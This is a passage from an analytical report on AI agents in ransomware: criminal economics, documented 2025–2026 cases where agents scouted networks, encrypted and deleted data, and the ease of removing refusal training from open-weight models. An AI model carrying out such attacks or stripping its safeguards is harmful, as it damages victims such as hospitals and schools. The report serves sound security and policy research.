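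Later returns look much worse. Cl0p had named about 71 victims of its latest campaign by late September 2026, and GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments, according to Hinton. Most of the stolen material was engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on a victim than customers' personal data would. ShinyHunters also steals data without locking systems, but payments traced to it averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. Cheap access to many victims is therefore worth little unless the gang finds something the victims would pay to protect.

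Arete (2026), a company that responds to ransomware attacks, found that gangs increasingly seemed to be using AI to pick out valuable information from stolen data. In the profit model, this would raise the chance of payment or the size of the ransom, which could add more to a gang's profit than another cut in computing costs.

### Negotiation and laundering

As attempts get cheaper, the work that follows a successful break-in becomes a gang's main expense. This work arises whether or not the victim pays. Suppose sorting the stolen data and negotiating cost $1,000 per successful break-in, with the other values from the example unchanged. When attempts cost $2,000, this work raises the break-even ransom by only 5%, from about $114,000 to $120,000. When attempts cost $50, it raises the break-even ransom from about $2,900 to about $8,600. Even if attempts cost nothing, the gang would need ransoms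 of about $5,700 to break even.

AI agents that negotiate with victims could remove part of that limit, and SentinelLABS expected criminals to have them by 2027. But some of the most profitable extortion of 2026 depended on personal contact. Coveware attributes much of the second quarter's high average payment to the Silent Ransom Group, whose members call law firm employees posing as IT support and sometimes visit their offices. AI could make some of these calls, but not the visits.

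Laundering is harder to scale up because each payment leaves a permanent record on the blockchain. A gang that collects $3 million from 1,000 small victims has far more payments to move and disguise than one that collects it from a single company. Chainalysis says that a group's laundering habits can identify it, and that investigators can use them to follow criminals from one ransomware brand to another. More transactions give investigators more chances to make the connection.

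A launderer who takes a fixed percentage has less effect on the break-even ransom. If fees reduced the attacker's share of the ransom from 70% to 56%, the break-even ransom would rise by a quarter (from about $2,900 to about $3,600 if each attempt costs $50). The more serious problem for attackers is finding enough exchanges and middlemen willing to handle the money.

### Whether victims believe that paying works

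A victim whose systems are locked can ask the gang to unlock a few files as proof, but a victim paying to keep stolen data private has no similar way to test the gang's promise. When police took down LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Until then, many advisers had told victims that the gang had a strong financial interest in keeping its word.

Coveware describes a similar case from June 2026, when a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. The names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret later appeared in leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group. In Proofpoint's survey, as reported by SC Media, 22% of British organisations that paid faced another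 extortion attempt.

Cheap attacks could make it harder for criminals to convince victims that they will keep their promises after being paid. An established gang that expects to collect from hundreds of future victims loses money if it gets a reputation for cheating. A newcomer with a cheap agent may want one payment and then disappear, and its broken promises make victims less willing to pay anyone. Pogorelec reports that the group Orova, for example, listed 35 victims in August 2026 and only two in September.

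Gangs might respond by doing more damage. Coveware expects some to return to simpler methods with more predictable results as threats over stolen data become less effective. If those gangs go back to locking systems, fewer victims might be able to refuse to pay, and attacks would disrupt hospitals and factories more often.

### Competition and arrests

More attackers do not necessarily mean more ransom money. According to Pogorelec, the ten most active groups' share of leak-site victims fell from 71% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the third, and 42 brands claimed their first known victims that quarter. If two gangs enter the same network, the second may find that the owner has already paid, cut off access or run out of money. Coveware reports that companies are tiring of repeated thefts of the same customer data, and that they often learn from a single extortion how little they gain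 by negotiating.

Gangs also attack each other. In September 2026, ShinyHunters reportedly broke into Cl0p's leak site, claimed to have its source code and internal records, and demanded money and a public apology. Pogorelec notes that rivals may have been using the ShinyHunters name. Either way, a gang has to spend money protecting its own systems, and cheaper attacks raise that cost too.

The more attacks a criminal launches, the more police attention they attract. Suppose each attempt carries a one in 10,000 chance of arrest, and the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid prison. The risk of arrest is then equivalent to a cost of $100 per attempt, twice the illustrative $50 for the attempt itself, and free computing would not reduce that risk.

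Chainalysis concludes that action against ransomware gangs and the hosting companies they rely on has raised the gangs' costs without drastically reducing attacks. In autumn 2026, Spanish and German police working with Europol dismantled a gang called KillSec and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. LockBit never fully recovered from the 2024 police operation and posted fewer victims in each quarter of 2026, but many of its affiliates seem to have joined other groups. Criminals in countries that tolerate ransomware can treat the risk of arrest as close to zero, so police pressure does least to restrain the attackers best placed to use cheap agents on a large scale.

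## AI in ransomware attacks so far

By December 2026, investigators had found that affiliates of several established ransomware groups and at least one newcomer had used AI agents in attacks. In the best-documented cases, the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model through a commercial service, or a model that nobody has publicly identified. The number of ransomware victims worldwide reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, but it had been growing about as fast before any open-weight model could take over a test network.

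### An extortion campaign run with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used it to look for weak points, help with the break-ins, sort the stolen records and suggest how much each victim might pay. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not lock any systems, so the attacks were not ransomware in the strict sense.

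A person directed the campaign, and Anthropic did not report whether any victim paid. Anthropic could describe the case in detail because the criminal's requests passed through its servers. It closed the accounts once it understood what was happening.

### JadePuffer

The JadePuffer attack of June 2026 got more attention because an agent seemed to have done nearly everything. According to Sysdig's report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the agent entered one server through a flaw that had been public for more than a year and searched it for passwords and for keys to paid AI services. It then attacked a second server, which held a company's live database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

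Clark gives several reasons to think that a model was in control. The attacker sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why a target was worth attacking, and people rarely write such comments in code they will use once. When a login failed, the attacker sent a correct 15-line fix 31 seconds later. The attacker also responded to text planted on the target in a way that required understanding it. The planted text suggests that the first server was at least partly a trap for hackers, although Clark describes the second as a real production server.

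The attack was badly designed for making money. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so nobody could have unlocked the records for a victim who paid. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet, which the operator might control. Sysdig found no evidence to support a comment in the code that the attacker had copied the databases before deleting them.

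Aaron Walton, the Expel analyst, thought much of the coverage overlooked the person behind the agent. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Walton points out that a human operator directed the model, and that the missing key and doubtful payment address made this operator look like an amateur. Sysdig's evidence is consistent with more human help than the headlines implied. The agent used an administrator's password for the database that Sysdig never saw it find, so somebody may have supplied it. CyberScoop also reports that the agent did not carry out every step. Some retellings went further than the evidence. Axios wrote that the hacker's agents had negotiated with the victim, but Clark describes only a note with a contact address.

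Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation. JadePuffer is good evidence that an amateur with an AI agent can do the damage, but it does little to show that the amateur can collect a ransom, which also requires a working decryption key and a victim who believes it will work.

*JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a second JadePuffer attack on the first server within weeks, using purpose-built ransomware. It targeted about 180 types of file, including those that companies use to store AI models and training data. Sysdig estimated that recreating the lost work would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model. When the ransomware failed to download, the attacker went through six scripts in under five and a half minutes and ended up with one that worked. The new ransomware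 handled its encryption keys in a way that would normally let a gang sell the victim a working key, so the operator had apparently learned from the first attempt. However, it could not steal data, and Sysdig found no leak site.

Neither account identifies the model. Clark mentions that criminals can run agents on stolen AI accounts at almost no cost, and JadePuffer's agent was looking for that kind of access.

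### Affiliates who work with agents

Established groups offer better evidence about ransomware as a business. Operators in the Aurora gang used AI agents between the break-in and the final encryption. At least one Aurora affiliate, a Russian speaker, left a working directory open to the internet, and the security company CloudSEK found in it evidence of activity against more than 20 organisations from April to July 2026. According to *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan Cyberattacks Against More Than 20 Organizations*, from Cyber Security News, the affiliate gained substantial access at 17 of them, and the campaign covered nine countries. Only four had appeared on Aurora's leak site when CloudSEK published its findings.

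CloudSEK also recovered keys that let it read earlier ransom negotiations, and it traced a resulting payment with help from TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracking company. The Aurora case therefore gets closer to the end of the forecast's chain of events than the JadePuffer case does. We still do not know how many of the AI-assisted attacks ended in a payment, or whether the affiliate would have failed without the agent.

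In September 2026 an affiliate of the group 3AM broke into a British school network and used it to reach other schools. Baciu inferred from the timing of the commands that a person had chosen the tasks and a model had handled the retries. Other signs of a model included numbered versions of the same script and a wrong guess about how the schools' backup software accepted logins, which looked as if a model had written it from memory without checking the manual. Much of the work was connecting the schools' separate account systems, where one wrong detail stops the whole job. Baciu thinks this work suits a model well because it progresses by reading an error message and trying again.

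But Bitdefender, Baciu's company, saw only the victims' side and could not rule out that a person was copying commands and results back and forth by hand.

CloudSEK saw the attacker's side of a November case involving the group Rhysida. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes an exposed server containing ransomware, stolen data and notes in fluent Russian. The affiliate used an AI coding agent to scout, build tools and keep track of the campaign. Files saved at the end of a session recorded what the attacker had learned about a victim, so that a new session could continue from there. The human chose the targets and had to approve sensitive actions, including any test of a stolen password.

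Most of this affiliate's attempts failed. A scan of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw produced no confirmed break-in, and several rounds of password guessing produced no valid login. It got in through leaked passwords on systems without a second login check, a default password at a forestry company, and a widely used analytics product that its owners had not patched. The harm was still serious. CloudSEK considers this affiliate the most likely source of a data leak at a Brazilian state court, where a second login check had blocked one attempted login.

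The coding agent in the Rhysida case is open-source software, but the model it used may have been closed. The agent sends requests to a model and carries out the replies, and it can do this with either an open-weight or a closed model. IntelFusions does not name the model used.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | What went wrong for the attacker | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
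| Extortion campaign, summer 2025 | Scouted, helped with break-ins, sorted data, drafted demands | Directed the campaign | Anthropic closed the accounts | Claude (closed) |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | Nearly all the steps seen in the attack | Launched the agent, perhaps supplied a password | Nobody kept the encryption key | Not identified |
| Aurora, April–July 2026 | Mapped networks, found passwords, moved between machines | Broke in, deployed the ransomware | An affiliate left files exposed | Mostly Anthropic's (closed), later others, including Moonshot's |
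| 3AM, September 2026 | Apparently corrected and retried failed steps | Apparently chose each task | Some commands contained wrong details | Not identified |
| Rhysida, autumn 2026 | Scouted, built tools, kept records | Chose targets, approved sensitive actions | Most attempts failed | Not identified |

Of these five cases, only Aurora has a known link to a developer of open-weight models, Moonshot. But its operators reached Moonshot's models through a commercial coding assistant, whose provider could have kept records and closed their accounts. So none of the five is a confirmed example of what worries Saxe most, a criminal running a capable model where nobody else can see it.

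### AI use in the busiest groups

Some of the groups with the most victims also use AI. Takeda's study for Cisco Talos, *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (2026), reports that Qilin was using AI to make its operations more efficient. By March 2026, Qilin had been the most active group worldwide for three quarters in a row. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) attributes 338 of the 2,122 victims on leak sites in the first quarter (about 16%) to Qilin.

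SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (October 2026) describes exposed AI infrastructure that affiliates of those two groups were using for break-ins. CloudSEK had also found an affiliate of The Gentlemen directing attacks through an AI assistant, according to IntelFusions. IBM researchers investigated an early 2026 attack by criminals who deploy the Interlock ransomware. The criminals kept access to a server for more than a week with a program that an AI model had probably written. They introduced the program late in the attack, possibly as a live test.

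The forecast's fourth claim, that criminals will adopt the models, is so far well supported for AI in general, but there is still little evidence for open-weight models in particular.

AI's effect on these groups' results is harder to determine. The Gentlemen listed 48 victims in January 2026 and 105 in July, and at least some of its affiliates used AI. But a group's listings also rise when it recruits affiliates from its rivals. Affiliates also choose many of their own tools, so one affiliate's use of AI is weak evidence that the rest of the group uses it.

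### Worldwide counts of victims

If AI had already set off a wave of ransomware attacks, the number of victims should eventually rise. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* counted 1,592 new victims on leak sites, about the same as in the previous quarter. Check Point counted 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026 and, as Pogorelec reported, 2,830 in the third, 78% more than a year earlier.

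Check Point's count grew steadily over the year, by 33% between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 and by another 33% over the next two quarters. The first rise came before Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview first took over AISI's test network in the spring, and months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.

Other counts also put the start of the rise in 2025. TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds* reports that GuidePoint counted 7,515 victims that year, with a record in the last quarter. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) describes a sustained increase from October 2025 to March 2026, as new groups added victims without displacing the established ones.

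GuidePoint's growth rate for 2025 gives a rough idea of what the old trend would have produced. If the counts from the third quarter of 2025 had grown by another 58%, they would have come fairly close to the actual figures:

| Company counting | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026, at 58% growth | Third quarter of 2026, actual | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check Point | 1,592 | about 2,515 | 2,830 | 13% above |
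| Comparitech | about 1,630 | about 2,580 | 2,627 | 2% above |

Comparitech's 2025 figure is calculated from its reported growth of 61%. The two companies' totals for the same quarter of 2026 differ by 8%, so an excess of 2% is too small to be meaningful, and an excess of 13% in a single quarter is suggestive at most. If a wave means a full year clearly above the trend, there has not yet been one on record.

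The recent rise in ransomware counts looks dramatic against the flat middle of 2025, but against the whole year it looks like a continuation of earlier growth. Criminals also used closed models throughout this period, so AI may have contributed to that earlier growth as well. There is no visible jump in the counts after the strongest open-weight releases.

Check Point's monthly counts were also slightly lower, on average, after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on about 27 July. They averaged 933 for August (1,042) and September (824), compared with 964 for July, calculated by subtracting those two months from the quarterly total. The comparison is weak because DeadLock's batch of apparently old cases may have inflated July's count. Gangs also often list a victim only after negotiations fail, so attacks in September could appear in October or later.

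The security company NCC counted 1,073 victims for August, according to *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026). This is close to Check Point's figure, but the agreement is only weak evidence that either is accurate, since companies that read the same leak sites will repeat the same false claims. CYFIRMA cautions in *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) that its own figures may include duplicates, disputed cases and old victims. The Russian security company Kaspersky instead reported a decline in attacks, according to TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*. An antivirus company can count attempted attacks on its customers' machines as well as leak-site posts, and the two counts may follow different trends.

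The growing number of small gangs is also an uncertain sign of AI use. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports that the top ten groups' share of activity was the lowest on record. But Check Point also found ransomware activity unusually fragmented in the third quarter of 2025, and it was concentrated again by the following spring. New gangs could be multiplying because AI agents make them viable, or this could be another temporary shift.

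### Japan

In Japan, Takeda counted 90 organisations hit by ransomware from January to July 2026, up 4.7% from 86 in the same months of 2025. This rise was far smaller than the worldwide growth in the third quarter.

Counts of 86 and 90 are small enough that, if attacks arrive independently, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 41%. The true growth in Japan could therefore have been substantial, but growth of 61% or 78% would be hard to reconcile with the data.

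Most of the gap between Japan's modest rise and the global record may come from the dates, because Takeda's period includes only one month of the record quarter. Check Point called its count for the first quarter of 2026 the second-highest for any first quarter, so worldwide listings early in the year were still below an earlier peak. Japan's rise is a reason not to treat the global record as typical of every country, though it provides little information about what happened after July.

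The Japanese victims were also smaller. Organisations with capital of less than 1 billion yen made up 78% of those whose size Takeda could establish, up from 69% in 2025. This shift is consistent with cheaper attacks making small firms worth attacking, but in samples of fewer than 100, a difference of nine percentage points could easily be chance.

### The claim that 84% of attacks involved AI

The most widely quoted figure about AI and ransomware comes from a survey, which linked AI to 84% of attacks. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) gives this figure, and CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported it in October. Semperis sells products for protecting and recovering login systems.

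The 84% combines two kinds of attack, according to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026). In the survey, 40% of respondents reported an AI-based attack, and 44% reported that attackers had manipulated the organisation's own AI agents or systems. The second kind is a real problem, but it depends on the AI that victims install. A criminal who tricks a company's AI assistant into handing over a file may use no AI of their own. The 40% is therefore the relevant figure for attackers' use of AI.

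Even that figure is a share of respondents, many of whom had experienced several attacks. In *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack within a year. Suppose each had suffered three, and a respondent answered yes if any of them involved AI. If 16% of attacks involved AI, about 41% of organisations would have had at least one such attack (1 − 0.84³). On the same assumptions, the headline figure of 84% of organisations would correspond to about 46% of attacks. The real numbers of attacks per organisation are not public, so these figures only illustrate how far the share of organisations can differ from the share of attacks.

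The polling company Censuswide surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals for Semperis in the first half of 2026. They worked in nine countries, all at organisations where ransomware had disrupted business, so the survey excludes attacks that the victim's defences stopped early. If AI helps attackers get past those defences, AI-assisted attacks will make up a larger share of the attacks in the survey than of all attempted attacks. Semperis also chose its sample differently in earlier years, so the survey cannot show whether AI use has grown.

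A bigger problem is that respondents often couldn't know whether attackers had used AI. Bitdefender's specialists had detailed records from the school attack and still presented the model's role as an interpretation. An IT manager who received a well-written fraudulent email has much less evidence.

Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, reports on a survey by Proofpoint, which sells email security. In the survey, 65% of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective, mainly through more convincing emails, impersonation and password theft. When asked why their defences had failed, 40% said the first message had looked legitimate. Ryan Kalember of Proofpoint concluded that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it. An ordinary chatbot can write a convincing email, so even if the 65% figure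 is accurate, it provides little evidence about agents that take over networks, or about open weights.

### The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper

The Semperis figure resembles an earlier one that did not hold up under scrutiny. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two, including a co-founder, worked at the security company Safe Security.

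According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the exact figure was 80.83% of recorded ransomware events. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense, and fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the methods. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT removed the paper from its website and announced a revised version.

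Critics' main objection was that the paper classified criminals rather than attacks. It counted an attack as an AI attack if the group behind it was thought to use AI for any purpose, and it did not explain how the researchers had established that. If one affiliate of a large group used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, this method would count all of the group's attacks that year as AI attacks. The error would be even larger today, now that Talos has linked Qilin to AI use and SOCRadar has linked affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen to it.

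The Semperis survey asked victims about their own experience, so it does not have this flaw. The two figures come from different methods with different weaknesses, and their similarity should not make either more credible.

### Why attribution is hard

A good estimate of AI's share would need a representative sample of attacks and a reliable test for AI in each. Neither exists.

Leak sites are the closest thing to a public list of ransomware victims, but they mainly list those who did not pay. If agents made gangs better at finding data that victims would pay to protect, some of the most successful AI-assisted attacks would never appear there. In the Aurora case, the leak site listed only four of the 17 organisations where the affiliate had gained access. Some of the others may have paid, and some attacks may have failed later. JadePuffer had no leak site, so a wave of similar amateurs could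 leave the number of listings almost unchanged. Listings also don't show how the attacker got in.

Investigators examining a victim's systems look for signs of AI use, such as explanatory comments, very fast corrections and mistakes about details that a manual would have settled. These signs can mislead, because a person may reuse a script that a model wrote for somebody else, and a model may write code that looks human. The signs will probably become harder to find as models make fewer mistakes. Commands on a victim's machine also give little indication of which model produced them. The model remains unidentified in both cases known mainly from evidence on the victim's side, JadePuffer and 3AM.

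Identifying the model used in an attack usually requires the developer's records or access to a server that the attacker failed to secure. Developers' records miss criminals who run open-weight models privately, so known cases can greatly understate these models' share. Suppose 200 ransomware criminals use AI, half through closed services and half by running open models themselves. Developers catch 20 of the closed-service users, and researchers find exposed servers belonging to 5% of the remaining 180 criminals. The public would then know of 24 criminals using closed models and five using open ones, so open models would seem to account for 17% of cases when their true share was 50%.

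Exposed servers also mostly reveal the work of careless criminals. The evidence on Aurora and Rhysida, SOCRadar's findings and CrowdStrike's study of four hacking groups all came from such servers. Axios lists unprotected servers and prompts left in malware among the basic mistakes common in early AI-assisted attacks. People who make these mistakes may also use agents badly in other ways, so a better-organised affiliate could achieve more than the many failures in the Rhysida case suggest.

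However, security companies have good reason to publish a case involving an AI agent and little reason to publish another ordinary break-in, so readers of their reports will tend to overestimate how often attackers use AI. Even basic facts about a published case can be in dispute. Shortly before CloudSEK linked its November case to a Russian-speaking Rhysida affiliate, the security company Hunt.io attributed activity on some of the same servers to a Chinese-speaking group.

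Incident responders and insurers could get a usable estimate of how often attackers use AI by examining a random sample of attacks, including those where the victim paid, for signs of it. To learn how often the model is open-weight, investigators would also need access to the attackers' machines, which they mostly get when police seize the machines or a criminal leaves one unsecured.

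## Safeguards built in before the weights are released

When a criminal runs an open-weight model on private machines, the only safeguards left are the ones its developer built into the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and try to make the model hard to modify. The developer can also retrain a copy to be as harmful as possible and test that copy before deciding whether to publish. Filtering the training data has worked fairly well in experiments on biological weapons knowledge but has done much less against hacking. Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model still took over a protected test network and didn't refuse any of AISI's tasks.

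### Trained refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by giving it many harmful requests during training and rewarding it for declining them. Testers then give the finished model new harmful requests and count how often it refuses.

Developers find it hard to decide which hacking requests a model should refuse, because a model that refused every request to find a flaw would be useless to the people who maintain software. So far, models have refused few of these requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models never refused a task in the company's own cyber tests. OpenAI's closed o3 model refused 0.7% of the time. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, and Martin notes that AISI did not have to modify or trick Kimi K3.1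 Pro to get it to comply.

Test tasks can look like legitimate security exercises, so these results do not prove that the models would help someone who openly asked for help extorting a hospital. In NYU's Ransomware 3.0 experiment, for example, the larger gpt-oss model often refused to read out private files.

Stricter refusals would mainly stop casual misuse. Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Refusal training comes later and leaves those abilities in place. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general ability. Only one person has to do this and upload the result, and the thousands of unrestricted models that ThreatDown counted show that many people are willing to.

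### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned a skill, an attacker cannot unlock it by removing the model's refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, using knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on a filtered version.

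The filter searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and stayed in the training data. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. A milder version used a small language model to check some of them and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

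The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the missing subject. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. A determined attacker could train on more text, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training.

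Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because models can learn from fragments of otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford's models were too small to show real dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

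The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. The filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but was not noticeably worse at biology. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

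Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and about 1,500 times as large as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford's results are encouraging on this point, but they come from a narrow range of small models.

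| Model | What the developer reduced | Parameters | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents on dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | Much less of the targeted knowledge |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens | Up to 1.8 billion | About chance on two medical exams |
| gpt-oss | Several biology datasets, by about half | 120 billion | No clear effect |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security material in later training | About 3 trillion | 81.0% on an exploit test, against 90.5% unfiltered |

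The gpt-oss result is weak evidence against filtering. OpenAI found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without cutting the biology data. But half of a very large dataset may still be enough for a model to learn a subject.

A more serious problem is that a model can use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about dangerous biology when given a relevant text. A safeguard added after pretraining helped prevent this, but combining different kinds of attack defeated every defence tested.

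### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering. They leave open whether it can limit hacking, because the dangerous skill is so closely tied to useful ones.

Spreading through a network is mostly ordinary computing, such as reading error messages, writing short programs and working out which account can reach which machine. Filtering all of this out of the training data would produce a model that could not program, and programming is a large part of what companies like Moonshot sell. The model would keep most of the skill if the filter removed only writing about attacks. O'Brien and colleagues could delete about one document in twelve without harming general ability because most users never need what those documents teach.

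Defenders also need to know how attacks work. Someone repairing a flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it, and someone testing a network has to try the attack. Vaccine researchers likewise study dangerous viruses, but far more organisations maintain software than make vaccines. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A thorough filter would remove some of that benefit.

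An agent can also make up for missing knowledge much faster on a computer than in a laboratory. A biology experiment may take weeks and fail without explanation, while a wrong command usually produces an error message within seconds. The agent can read the message, consult the software's manual and try again. Casper and colleagues discuss another technique, in which developers teach a model false information about dangerous procedures. It is poorly suited to hacking because the agent would soon discover that the false procedures did not work.

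Rathi and Radford's success in separating medicine from biology gives some hope that a fine enough filter could separate exploit writing from programming. However, they mostly tested what their models knew, using exam questions and common medical queries, and such knowledge matters less when an agent can look facts up and keep trying.

### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published a rare comparison of a large model with and without a filter for hacking skills. Maier explains that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during post-training, the stage after pretraining. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in the model's trial-and-error exercises. It removed both for the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming material.

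Moonshot then tested a filtered and an unfiltered version of the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, with the software's usual protections switched on. Each version received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run any code the model supplied. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version on 81.0%.

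The filter therefore doubled the failure rate after three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could recover much of the loss by trying again. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to about 43% (1 − 0.095^⅓ and 1 − 0.19^⅓). The filtered version would reach 89% with a fourth attempt and 94% with a fifth. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the filtered version may no longer be able to complete some of them, however many attempts it gets.

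The true effect could also be smaller than it looks. Both percentages could come from as few as 21 tasks, with one version solving 19 and the other 17, and a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Many larger numbers of tasks would also fit the percentages, and with several hundred, the difference would be unlikely to be chance.

One likely reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot began filtering late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The overlap between hacking and programming could also explain the result, and Moonshot's comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The comparison is therefore better evidence about a late, low-effort filter than about a thorough one.

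The extra training also outweighed the filter. Moonshot acknowledged that the filtered model was better at exploits than its predecessor. In July, Kimi K3 had failed to run code of its choosing in any of ExploitBench's 41 browser tasks. Moonshot's test uses different software and gives hints, so comparing zero with 81% would exaggerate the improvement, but the model Moonshot released was clearly more dangerous than the one it replaced.

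### What AISI's results say about the filter

In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks it was given. This showed that the model would attempt attacks, but it is not evidence that filtering failed, because filtering is meant to reduce a model's ability to carry them out.

The range scores, which are comparable to those of Mythos 5, measure ability, and they show that the filtered model could still take over a small protected network. They don't show that the filter had no effect, because AISI did not compare the model with the unfiltered version, which might have done better. Even with that comparison, ten attempts would have revealed only a very large difference. The filtered version succeeded three times on the easier range, so the unfiltered version would have needed about nine successes for a convincing result.

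The filter and the ranges also concern different skills. Moonshot measured exploit writing, while an agent on AISI's ranges mostly has to find and combine known weaknesses. Ransomware affiliates mostly need the skill that the ranges test, so even a filter that completely removed a model's ability to write exploits might do little to prevent ransomware.

Moonshot justified the release by saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard sets no fixed limit, because it rises with every new closed model. If three months is the test, then from mid-February 2027 Moonshot could publish a model almost as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest range in every run. The standard also treats closed models with monitoring and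 open models as equally available to criminals. Moonshot can reply that many criminals get past those safeguards anyway, and the cases from 2026 support this. But as Maier points out, outsiders cannot check Moonshot's comparison with closed models, because it used an internal test.

### Training a model to resist modification

Some developers try to build safeguards that last even when somebody trains the model further. Unlearning is meant to erase an ability after the model has acquired it. Other methods simulate tampering during training to make the model resistant to it. Researchers measure the result by counting how many steps of further training are needed to restore the ability.

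According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have consistently undone leading safety training and unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The most resistance confirmed by independent testing is several hundred steps, although developers often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples. Models that resisted tampering for longer tended to lose general knowledge and fluency.

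Filtered training data has held up better, but Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They do not know whether collecting the right training material would be a serious obstacle. It is probably a small one for hacking, because large public collections of exercises already exist for security students. A model's size may provide more protection. Training a model as large as Kimi K3 takes even more hardware than running it, so a modification that costs tens of dollars on a small model would cost much more on Kimi K3, though a well-funded gang could still pay for it.

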